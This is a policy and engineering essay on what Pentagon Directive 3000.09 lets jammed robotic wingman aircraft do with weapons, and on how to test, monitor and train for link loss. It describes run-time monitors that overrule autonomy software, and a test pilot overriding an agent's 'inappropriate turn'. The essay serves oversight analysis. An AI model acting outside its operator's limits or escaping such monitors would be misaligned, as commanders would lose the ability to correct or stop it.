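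The new wording is weaker where the aircraft misbehaves by accident. If a software fault made a jammed wingman attack an aircraft that nobody had selected, the design would have broken an explicit requirement of the 2012 text. Under the 2023 text, the fault would not trigger a senior review, because it is not an intended mode of operation. Designers must instead minimise failures, and the glossary lists jamming and communications degradation among the causes of "failure". According to the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, so someone has to decide how likely such an attack may be.

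The directive also limits what can go into a contingency plan. The commanders who run US operations may not use or modify a weapon outside its approved category without specific approval. A planner can move a patrol area, for example, but can't load instructions that let a semi-autonomous wingman choose its own targets.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre notes that the old text implied all three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, whereas now any one of them can. Heavy jamming in a major war could well lead to such a request.

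### Stop or ask

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, with or without a link, must also complete an attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get new input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version of this rule limited only the time. The 2023 version added the area and other relevant constraints, and Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits in time and geography.

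Losing the link usually leaves the wingman with only the first option. Suppose a pilot approves an attack on one enemy aircraft, to be completed by 14:05 and within the 60 km by 30 km patrol box from the earlier example. The link fails at 14:02, and at 14:04 the target flies out of the box. With a working link, the wingman could ask permission to follow. Without one, it has to break off even if it has a clear shot, unless it can reach someone else with authority over it.

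The pilot's limits determine how tightly this restrains a wingman, and the directive gives no figures for them. The pilot could give permission for five minutes in a small area, which leaves little room for mistakes, or for six hours over an entire sea, during which a great deal can change.

If the enemy is jamming satellite navigation, the wingman may misjudge its own position and therefore the target's. A cautious design would estimate the possible error and hold fire when the target could be outside the area where the wingman is allowed to attack.

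A wingman can easily call off an attack before it launches a missile. After launch, it can stop the missile only if the missile can still receive commands and can turn aside or destroy itself.

### Self-defence and jamming

Two exemptions in the 2023 directive could matter to a wingman out of contact. Both let an autonomous weapon skip the senior review, though the weapon still needs a legal review and approval through the normal purchasing process.

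The first covers "operator-supervised" weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people, though the equipment may have people inside it. Scharre lists aircraft and vehicles among the objects that supervised weapons may attack, so a crewed enemy fighter would apparently qualify.

The 2012 exemption covered only the defence of sites and platforms with people on them, such as a ship under missile attack. In both versions, a weapon defending these must be intercepting a time-critical attack or a saturation attack, which is meant to overwhelm the defence with numbers. Scharre points out that the new exemption for uncrewed vehicles lacks this condition. Read literally, it could cover a wingman that fires at an approaching fighter before the fighter has fired at it.

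The second exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets. The 2012 text gave some forms of electronic attack as an example, which for a wingman would most obviously mean jamming a radar. This exemption doesn't require supervision, so a wingman with no link could choose an enemy radar and jam it, and the weapon would not have needed a senior review. Commanders can still insist on a human decision, as The War Zone's account of approval for some non-explosive attacks suggests.

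### Can anyone supervise a wingman that doesn't answer?

The self-defence exemption is harder to apply after the link fails because it depends on operator supervision. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, "including in the event of a weapon system failure".

The definition of the supervised category depends on how the aircraft was designed. Under a lenient reading, a wingman designed with an abort command that works when the link works remains supervised even while nobody can reach it.

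But the definition of a supervised weapon requires operators to be able to intervene during a failure, and the glossary counts jamming and communications degradation among the causes of failure. The better reading is therefore that operators must be able to intervene even under jamming, since a more lenient reading would count a weapon as supervised when nobody could stop it. On the stricter reading, a wingman whose only abort command travels over the datalink doesn't meet the definition, at least for attacks it makes out of contact.

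Scharre explains that the old rules required people to be near the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned, and that the 2023 version removed that requirement. A warship's crew can switch off a defensive gun that fires at the wrong target, but a wingman has no crew aboard, so people can stop its weapons only through the link.

Even with a good link, a pilot might not be able to supervise a wingman effectively. A missile flying at 1,000 metres per second covers 20 km in 20 seconds. In that time, a pilot who is also flying a fighter would have to notice the wingman's response, judge it and cancel it if it was wrong. Losing the link may therefore matter less in practice than it does legally.

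The wingman could switch off its self-defence missiles when it declares the link lost, or another aircraft could supervise it over a separate link. The Air Force could also ask the three officials to approve unsupervised self-defence. Switching the missiles off is the easiest option to justify, but an enemy who learned of it would know to jam a wingman before approaching it.

### Five cases

The table applies the 2023 directive to five situations. It assumes that the Pentagon treats the wingman as semi-autonomous, which is how the Air Force describes CCAs, and that the two exemptions are also available. The answers are inferences from the directive's text, which gives no worked examples like these.

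| When the link fails | What the directive appears to allow | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| After missile launch | Guiding the missile to the selected target | What to do if the wingman loses track of the target |
| After the pilot's consent but before launch | Firing at that target within the set time and area | Whether the Air Force would cancel the consent |
| After the pilot has approved a group of targets | Choosing which member to attack and when | How much the group can change |
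| Before a new threat appears | Tracking, avoiding and perhaps jamming it | Whether the wingman may shoot to protect a crewed fighter |
| Before an enemy attacks the wingman | Evading, releasing decoys and perhaps jamming | Whether firing back is still "supervised" |

### When the pilot has already chosen the target

The simplest case is a missile already in flight. Both American CCAs have fired the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that can receive target updates from the launching aircraft before its own radar takes over. These updates don't pass through the pilot's datalink, so a wingman that loses contact with its pilot can keep guiding the missile. The weapon remains semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the target.

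The directive requires that tactics for using homing missiles of this kind make it as likely as possible that the seeker sees only the selected targets when it switches on. If the wingman loses track of the target 40 seconds before the seeker switches on, the target could be 10 km from its last known position by the time it does, and the seeker might find a different aircraft there. If the missile can still receive commands, the stop-or-ask rule suggests diverting it.

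If the first missile misses, firing a second at the same target would still be semi-autonomous, because a human selected the target. But the pilot may have meant to approve only one shot, perhaps because a friendly aircraft was about to enter the area. The consent message should therefore state how many missiles the wingman may fire.

If the link fails after an operator consents to an attack but before launch, the directive appears to let the wingman fire. The 2012 sentence would have allowed it too, since the operator had already selected the target. But the wingman could attack the wrong aircraft. A target that disappears behind a mountain for 30 seconds could fly 7.5 km in that time, so a jet that the wingman then detects 5 km from the target's last position may be the target. It may also be another aircraft, in which case software that treats it as the target has in effect selected a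 new one. The wingman therefore needs a limit on how long it can lose sight of a target before the consent lapses.

The Air Force could also make every consent to fire lapse when the link fails, but an enemy could then stop a shot by jamming for a few seconds at the right moment. If consent survives, the wingman may fire at an aircraft that the pilot has since recognised as friendly, because the pilot can no longer cancel the order. This risk depends mostly on how old the consent is. After ten seconds it is unlikely to be out of date, but after ten minutes the wingman should not rely on it.

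Approving a group gives the wingman more freedom. If the pilot selects a formation of four bombers, the software can decide which to attack first and when to fire, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. The 2023 directive defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, not a type of aircraft. The 2012 text used the term without clearly defining it, and Scharre considers the new definition the directive's most significant clarification.

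The order "attack any enemy bomber that crosses this line" describes a class of targets rather than a specific group, such as "those four bombers." A wingman that follows such an order after losing its link is selecting its own targets, even if a pilot wrote and approved the order. A pre-briefed patrol of the kind described earlier would therefore need the senior review if it had permission to fire at whatever arrives.

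Formations also change. If two of the four bombers turn back and two fighters join the others, the wingman has to track each bomber separately and treat the fighters as unselected, because they were never part of the group. If it loses the whole formation for two minutes and then finds four bombers in roughly the right place, they may not be the same four. The directive gives no test for when a group has changed too much.

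### When nobody has chosen the target

A wingman operating as a semi-autonomous weapon can't fire at a threat that appears after the link fails, because no operator has selected that threat. It can track the threat, keep away from it and warn any other wingmen it can still reach. It may also be able to jam the threat's radar under the second exemption.

Another wingman can't select the target in the operator's place. The directive defines an operator as a person, so two wingmen that agree on a target are still acting without one. The pilot of a crewed fighter can act as the operator if the wingman can reach the fighter through another wingman and the pilot has authority over it.

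Planning for a threat before take-off helps only if the plan identifies individual targets. A planner might mark a missile battery beside a particular bridge as a target to attack if it switches on its radar. An instruction to attack any battery of the same model would describe a type of target and make the wingman autonomous. Even the specific instruction may not be enough, because the directive refers to targets that an "operator" has selected and defines an operator as someone who operates the platform or weapon. A planner at headquarters may not qualify, so the controlling pilot would be wise to confirm the target at the briefing. The battery may also have moved by the time the wingman arrives.

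The new threat may be an enemy missile flying towards the pilot's aircraft, such as an F-22, and a nearby wingman might be able to shoot it down. The 2023 directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed aircraft against time-critical attacks, and it added "networked" defence, in which the weapon need not be on the aircraft it protects. But a wingman that has lost its link is no longer supervised, so it would have to let the missile pass or act outside the exemption.

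When an enemy attacks the wingman itself, the aircraft has other defences to use first, none of which needs the self-defence exemption. It can turn away, dive, release flares or chaff (strips that reflect radar), or try to jam an incoming missile's radar.

Firing back does, and without a link the wingman probably doesn't meet its terms. The case for an exception is also weaker than it is for a ship, because losing an empty aircraft would cost the US something like $30 million but no lives. If the wingman fires by mistake, it could kill the crew of a friendly fighter. A pilot might fly close to restore contact, as the Su-57's pilot may have done over Ukraine, and a wingman with an out-of-date list of friendly aircraft could easily mistake the fighter for an attacker.

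However, a wingman that can't shoot back without a link is easier to destroy, and the fighters may need its remaining missiles later in the battle. A compromise would be to let it shoot only at incoming missiles, which have no one aboard. That requires sensors that can reliably tell a missile from an aircraft, and a weapon that can hit a missile.

### The YFQ-44A missile shot

In 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", which apparently existed only as data. The U.S. Air Force release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* contains two statements about control, one in its unsigned text and one from General Dale White, who is responsible for several of the Pentagon's major weapons programmes.

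| | Text of the release | General White |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Only a human operator decides to release a weapon, and keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times" | The aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters" |
| Taken literally under jamming | The pilot has lost control of the aircraft, so the statement is no longer true | The aircraft could fire if the pilot set the parameters before losing contact |
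| What the statement leaves open | Whether a decision made before the jamming counts | Whether the parameters identify a target or only describe one |

The release also states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons", which seems to contradict White. The two statements can both be true if the pilot selects an enemy aircraft and consents to the attack, and the software then waits for the right range, gives the missile its target data and launches it. The directive calls this semi-autonomous, and the release uses the same word for the aircraft.

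When the link works, that explanation reconciles the two statements, because the pilot can watch the sequence and stop it. Under jamming, the promise of control "at all times" can't be literally true. The Air Force may mean that the wingman will never fire without contact, in which case a human still decides whether to release weapons but doesn't control the aircraft. Or it may count earlier orders as continuing control, which would allow the wingman to fire when nobody can stop it.

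White's statement holds up better when the link fails, but it depends heavily on what "parameters" means. If they include a particular aircraft, a deadline and an area, the shot is the second of the five cases in the table. If they include only an area and a type of aircraft, the pilot has set the conditions and let the machine select the target. The machine would then be an autonomous weapon system under the directive, regardless of the term used in the release.

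The test can't show which meaning is right, because the Air Force doesn't report cutting the link before the shot. Engineers had earlier checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. In 2024, Frank Kendall described a default return to base and no "uncontrolled" engagements. This fits better with a wingman that holds its fire, but it doesn't rule out one that completes an attack its pilot has already approved.

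A senior review of the aircraft would suggest that it has, or may get, an autonomous firing mode, but the Pentagon does not discuss such reviews. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

### A new doctrine and an overdue directive

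The Pentagon has begun to plan for weapons with less human involvement. In April 2026 it approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets, without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg saw it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

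Human monitoring, or supervision "on the loop", ends when the link fails. A jammer could therefore force the doctrine's step from monitored to completely autonomous systems mid-flight, unless designers make the aircraft stop attacking when no one is monitoring it.

The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Like "at all times", the first claim holds for a jammed wingman only if the aircraft makes no critical decisions while it is out of contact, or if a human made them before it lost the link.

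On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered changes to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to issue an updated version, which set a deadline of 3 September. It also requires a review every year after that.

The memorandum requires military AI to be both controllable and robust, which is difficult to reconcile in a wingman without a link. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A wingman that stops attacking when jammed is easier to call controllable but less robust than one that carries on. Limits set before the flight can restrict what the aircraft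 does, but nobody can monitor or correct its actions until the link returns. The updated directive would be a natural place for the Pentagon to say how much of one quality it will give up for the other.

Outside experts disagree about how much else should change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon system should cover any software that selects targets and directs weapons, even if it runs outside the drone or missile. This could matter for a group of wingmen if the program that assigns their targets runs on only one of them or on a ground computer. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions rather than completely rewriting them.

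CSIS also treats the link as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, and wants the US to start experimenting with more autonomy now. It cites Russia's V2U drone as the closest anyone has come to a machine that finds and attacks targets on its own. The evidence is weaker than the argument suggests, because CSIS says in one passage that nobody has fielded full autonomy of this kind and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The V2U is also very different from a jet that flies with fighters. Still, Russia's use of it shows why the Pentagon feels pressure to loosen its rules, which bind only US forces.

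Congress may set its own rules. A Senate panel has approved provisions on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and LawAI finds provisions on the same subject in drafts of the 2027 defence bill.

No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2 December 2026) reports that the Pentagon's planned command for autonomous warfare should begin operating by October 2027, but does not mention a revised directive. A revision could exist without being public, as the targeting doctrine did for about two months. Until one is published, the 2023 text is the latest public guide to what an American wingman may do with its weapons.

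## Testing the behaviour and training the pilots

A pilot can't correct a wingman once the link fails, so any reason to trust the aircraft has to exist before then. How strong that reason is depends largely on whether the software follows a script or works out its own actions.

### Scripts and agents

A tester can check a scripted lost-link routine branch by branch. Suppose the script has the seven states listed earlier, from holding course to ending the flight, and six events can happen in each, such as the link returning or the fuel falling to the return level. That makes 42 cases. The tester puts the software into each state, triggers each event and compares the response with the plan. Simultaneous events add more cases, but the tester can still write down the correct response to each in advance.

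A successful test shows only that the software follows its lost-link procedure. The procedure may still be a bad plan, and a fault can stop it from running, as happened when a Navy Fire Scout flew towards Washington instead of returning to base.

A neural network turns measurements such as position and speed into commands, using a large set of numbers adjusted in training. None of those numbers is a rule like "if fuel is low, go home", so testers can't check the software branch by branch. They have to run it and watch what it does, and they can't run it in every situation. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, write that traditional methods may need hundreds of billions of hours of testing to show that an autonomous control system is safe. They cite a study of self-driving cars, so the figure is only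 a loose guide for jets.

The software's own estimate of its uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. An independent check matters most when conditions differ from the training data, and *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, points out that uncertainty estimates get worse in those conditions.

### The turn that Search corrected

Major Greg Search (2026) gives a rare first-hand account of this problem in *A Rulebook for Surprises*. A test pilot, he was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, the YFQ-42A. In autumn 2025 his job was to take over from the autonomy software, which he calls an "agent", if necessary.

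On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the software had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a mapped area and work out which way to turn to stay there. It made what Search calls an "inappropriate turn". He commanded the aircraft onto a pre-planned heading to reduce the chance of an unexpected turn causing a mid-air collision. He doesn't say whether the first turn broke a limit or only surprised the team.

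That difference is central to his argument. Test pilots normally treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, but an agent can find a good solution that nobody anticipated. In Search's example, a patrol area loses one corner. A human would adjust the route slightly, while an agent might cut across the corner to cover more ground. He wants operators to judge such surprises on their merits, a skill he considers necessary for "command without control", in which a person sets the task but does not direct how the agent carries it out.

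His correction worked because he could still send the aircraft a command. Without a link, nobody could have stopped the turn, and only people who could see the aircraft would have known about it. People therefore have to judge most unexpected behaviour beforehand, by replaying examples from simulations and test flights and deciding which to allow.

Search also treats the operator's attention as a limit on the link. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy may have time to send a wingman only one command every five minutes. At 250 metres per second, the wingman flies 75 km between commands. Its lost-link timer never runs out because its radio still receives heartbeats, but between commands the wingman gets no more direction than it would under jamming.

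Tests with a busy pilot provide some evidence about short link failures, but they don't reproduce the loss of position reports and sensor tracks, which keep arriving while the pilot is busy.

### A monitor that can overrule the software

Engineers don't have to prove that the complex software is safe if a simpler program can overrule it. This approach is called run-time assurance. *GURU* describes an early form, the Simplex architecture of 2001, in which a verified fallback takes control when the system nears the edge of its safe range. On a wingman it could work like this:

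1. The complex software proposes a command, such as "continue east".
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, height and speed, and predicts where the command would take it.
3. It compares the prediction with the safety limits.
4. If the aircraft would still have room for a safe manoeuvre, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
5. If not, it substitutes a safe command. It then repeats the check many times a second.

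Hobbs and colleagues distinguish several kinds of substitution. A filter changes the command as little as possible, while a switch replaces it with a planned manoeuvre. A latched system stays in control until set conditions are met, which avoids rapid switching back and forth.

The prediction is necessary because a jet can't stop at a boundary. In a level turn:

turn radius = speed² / (gravity × tangent of the bank angle)

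At 250 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, an aircraft's turn radius is about 3.7 km. A wingman heading straight towards the edge of its area must therefore start turning at least that far away, plus 250 metres for each second it takes to roll into the turn. A monitor that checked only whether the aircraft was still inside the area would act too late.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of such a monitor on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments. Their system, called Guardrails, predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn now, and measures how close it would come to a limit. It then blends two commands:

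command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. λ rises as the margin shrinks and reaches 1 when no margin is left. At λ = 0.3, the aircraft receives 70% of the pilot's command and 30% of the backup's.

In September 2024, the team flew 14 test points in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and out of closed airspace in the others. The jet exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded differently from the simplified model. It also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them.

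This is good evidence that the method works on a fighter, but a human gave the commands, not a neural network. Singletary and colleagues also left collision avoidance with other aircraft for future work, and Singletary, the lead author, runs a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to set when a monitor warns a test pilot, so that the pilot has time to abort a manoeuvre. On a wingman that has lost its datalink, the warning would have to trigger an automatic response instead.

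*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a simulated car's next action is safe and whether the car can still finish its mission afterwards. The second check would also suit a wingman on a long patrol, where extra turns that may each be harmless can together use up the fuel for the flight home.

### Limits that need no link

A monitor can enforce a limit without a link only if the aircraft itself can measure what the limit depends on.

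| Limit | What the monitor needs | Without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | The wingman's own height | It can enforce the limit |
| Permitted area | The wingman's own position | It can enforce the limit while navigation is reliable |
| Separation from other aircraft | Their positions | It can avoid only aircraft that the wingman's sensors detect |
| Deadline for an attack | An accurate clock | It can enforce the limit |
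| Whether a target is still lawful | Facts about the target and decisions made elsewhere | It can check only conditions set beforehand |

Better flight software can't fix the problem in the last row. The wingman can easily switch to a safe substitute, holding its fire, but without the datalink its monitor can't detect the reasons to do so, such as a ceasefire that began at 14:03 or headquarters having just identified the target as an airliner.

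A fault in the monitor is also a concern, because four wingmen with the same faulty monitor could all cross the same boundary. *GURU* notes that engineers in nuclear plants worry most about software faults shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. A second monitor of a different design would therefore give better protection than a second copy.

### A hazard analysis of a neural-network wingman

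The Hobbs study looked for such problems before anyone built the aircraft. It analysed a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation with a crewed fighter while a monitor prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside its area.

The researchers began with the losses they wanted to prevent, such as injury, damage or a failed mission, and the hazards that could cause them. They then drew a diagram of every command and report passing between the aircraft, the people and the software. For each signal, they considered what would happen if it was wrong, missing, early or late, or if it lasted too long or ended too soon. This method can find accidents in which no part breaks, such as when two working systems use different units for speed.

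| Problem | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The fighter's position report is wrong | Check that the report is plausible. If it isn't, the wingman tells the pilot or ground station why and follows a contingency plan |
| The position report is missing while the aircraft are close | The wingman alerts the pilot and operator that it can't locate the fighter, and follows a contingency plan |
| The pilot sends the wrong rejoin point | The wingman must not move to a point that violates safety. The pilot must double-check the point |
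| No rejoin point arrives | The wingman reports that it doesn't have one and follows a contingency plan |

A simple plausibility check can reject a report that a fighter flying at 250 metres per second has moved 5 km in one second. An error that grows by 20 metres each second is harder to detect, but after five minutes the reported position is 6 km from the true one.

Under three of the four requirements, the wingman must report the problem, which it may be unable to do if the link has failed. It then has only the contingency plan to follow. The study suggests keeping the current path, returning to base, circling or flying to a distant point, but doesn't choose between them. That choice matters most in close formation, where a wingman that keeps its path could hit a fighter that turns.

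The analysis also assumes daylight, good weather, a two-aircraft formation and no enemy. A safety pilot aboard the test wingman takes over if the monitor fails. An uncrewed wingman needs another automatic system as that last backup, and the study doesn't cover one.

### A trial of lost links

Hazard analysis identifies what to test. A sound trial would then vary the timing, duration and cause of the link failure, and what happens when a signal returns. It should include false recovery, in which the link only seems to be back.

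| What varies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Moment of loss | Level flight; a turn near the boundary; just after the pilot approves a simulated shot |
| Length of loss | Two seconds; two minutes; 15 minutes |
| Cause | Jamming; terrain; a radio fault; a one-way link; deliberate silence |
| Return of the signal | The real pilot reconnects; the signal lasts two seconds; an enemy replays an old order |

These examples alone make 135 combinations, not counting flights where the link never returns. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, accepts that testing every combat scenario live is not feasible. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) favours simulation checked against physical tests, and experiments designed to get the most information from limited resources. For a wingman, that could mean running most combinations in a simulator with the real flight computer, then flying some of them to check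 the simulator.

The trial should measure task completion, boundary violations and safe recovery separately, because a single score could hide a gain in one that came at the expense of another. A wingman that turns for home after every two-second gap in the datalink may never cross a boundary, but it will complete few patrols. Safe recovery should mean either a safe landing or a correct return to the pilot's control. A wingman that accepts an order replayed by the enemy has failed, even if it lands undamaged.

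Each run also needs a matching run with a working link, or testers can't tell whether the lost link caused a failure. The driving framework's evaluation has several of these features. It tests six methods with the same traffic and the same faults, some lasting and some partly recovering, over 108 runs per method. It records mission success, boundary violations, recovery and how often the monitor rejects a sound command.

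### What 300 successes prove

Suppose a wingman passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of getting that perfect result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A wingman that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials about one time in 20. If 500 such aircraft each lost their link once, about five would fail. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 trials without a failure. Even if the 14 Guardrails test points had been independent repeats of one test, they would show with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 19%.

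The trials must be independent because running the same simulation 300 times with nearly identical settings gives much less evidence than 300 varied trials. Dividing the trials equally among five causes of link loss leaves only 60 for each, so the bound for jamming alone is about 5%. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will look for different ones.

According to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, Colonel Helfrich distinguishes flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, from mission autonomy, which carries out tactics and tasks. Keeping the two separate lets the Air Force update mission autonomy quickly without touching the safety-critical controls. If the lost-link behaviour is part of mission autonomy, each update could change it, and testers would need to repeat at least some of the trials.

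### What the public test reports leave out

The Air Force's testing process could include link-loss trials, but no public report appears to give a link-loss result for either American CCA. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* describes tests by the manufacturers, independent evaluations at Edwards and assessments by the Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

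The reports usually cover successful flights. *Anduril's YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* (Cranny-Evans, 2026) quotes a company statement that the software completed all the required test points, and describes an in-flight switch to Anduril's own software. The Jerusalem Post reported that the experimental unit flew daily YFQ-44A sorties from Edwards in April 2026 with a rugged laptop control kit.

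The Air Force has almost certainly tested a lost-link routine, since it would be reckless to fly an uncrewed jet without one. But the public doesn't know how many trials there were, what caused the link losses, how long they lasted, or how many times the routine failed or a human intervened. Without these details, "successful" could mean one planned return to base in clear weather or hundreds of varied trials.

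Realistic jamming is also difficult to arrange. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more equipment that can imitate enemy radars, satellite-navigation jammers and datalink jammers, and for realistic simulated ranges to test autonomous systems. Testers rated the F-15's new electronic-warfare system effective, for example, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective’* reports that range limits kept them from fully exploring its performance. A wingman could likewise pass every available test and then meet jamming that no range could reproduce.

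Defence Industry Europe quotes a participant in a 2026 CCA exercise who preferred an 85% solution today to a 100% solution that never arrives. That is sensible for many features, because pilots can report problems and work around them, but they can't do this for a gap in the lost-link behaviour while the wingman is out of contact.

### Training for silence

Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of CCA operating manuals, which are not public but which Search has reviewed. He writes that operators have no guidance on how to judge whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken". He proposes a separate manual on supervising agents, which would apply to different aircraft.

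Tasks would be rated by how hard they are for the agent, which can differ from how hard they are for a person. An agent trained to patrol a rectangle may struggle with an irregular area that a human would find easy. Simulators would estimate the chance of success under different conditions, and a task would count as harder if the operator had little time to send the commands the task requires.

Such ratings would help a pilot decide whether to send a wingman somewhere the link may fail. If the wingman stays inside a simple patrol area in 99% of simulated link losses but inside an irregular one in only 80%, the pilot can choose the simple area. But the ratings are useful only if the simulator represents combat well, and Search tells operators to consider how sensor data differs between training and live missions.

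After the link fails, the pilot needs to predict what the wingman is doing. A simulator instructor could cut the link without warning, wait five minutes, and ask the pilot to mark the wingman's position, its current task and the time it will leave. The pilot could then practise approaching it, checking its state and sending a first order. Crews need to practise the recovery too, as shown by the Reaper that crashed after its link failed at touchdown.

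Some of these exercises should include a wingman that departs from its plan. Otherwise pilots may learn to rely on the briefed position and fly through airspace they expect to be empty. Pilots also need to know when a software update changes the lost-link behaviour, because they could go to the wrong place if they relied on the old behaviour.

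## Whether the pilot's authority survives

A pilot who has trained for lost links may be able to predict what the wingman is doing, but still can't change it. The pilot remains in command in one sense, because jamming prevents the pilot from giving the wingman orders but doesn't take away the right to give them. It is harder to say whether the wingman's actions under the pilot's earlier orders still count as the pilot's decisions.

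Diplomats have debated a general version of this question at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records that the chair asked whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". Governments and campaigners have given three main answers but rarely mention lost links, so applying those answers to a jammed wingman is partly inference.

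### Three answers

One answer is that people can exercise authority in advance. Türkiye took this view in September 2026. Its delegate said, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that the draft rules on human control allow autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for self-protection and navigation. She added that the rules should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

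The best argument for this view is that, in armed forces, commanders have always kept their authority when they could no longer intervene. A gun crew can't recall a shell after firing it. A submarine captain may carry out orders that are days old, and nobody thinks the admiral's authority lapsed when the boat dived.

Human Rights Watch puts more weight on the power to revise. In its September 2026 statement to the talks, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked states to keep two points in the text: that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters, and that people can deactivate or neutralise the weapon. It doesn't discuss jamming there, but if people can't reach a wingman, it would have to be built to deactivate itself.

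The pilot's authority arguably ends when the link is lost, because an order rests on a judgement about a situation, and the reasons to withdraw it usually appear later. A driver who sets the cruise control and falls asleep has chosen the car's speed but no longer controls the car. However, this argument also seems to condemn many ordinary missiles, which nobody can recall after launch.

The remaining answer is to accept delegation within tight limits. The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, the GGE on LAWS, revised a draft text over more than two years. In the version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), the group asks states to make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects. States could do this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.

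The same draft calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. A jammed wingman that disables its own missiles at 14:20 would comply without a link if either measure is enough, but not if states must provide both. The argument for such limits is that they leave the pilot less to revise, because the pilot has already considered most of what the machine can do.

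The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants stricter limits. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. A military radar remains a military objective, but a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it is carrying troops, so approval to attack the bus can be out of date within minutes.

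This restriction would therefore reduce the need to recall a wingman. But in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC also asked for effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. A wingman with narrow limits and no link would satisfy only part of that position.

American lawyers start from a different premise. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that the law's duties fall on people and that a weapon doesn't have to make legal judgements itself. In Geneva, US delegations have argued that what matters is whether the machine carries out the intentions of commanders and operators. The US has also opposed a new binding treaty, arguing that existing law is enough. The US position is close to Türkiye's in principle, but Directive 3000.09 adds limits of time and area, which bring US policy closer to bounded delegation in practice.

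### What governments have agreed so far

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report a week later. He said it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, according to the session transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

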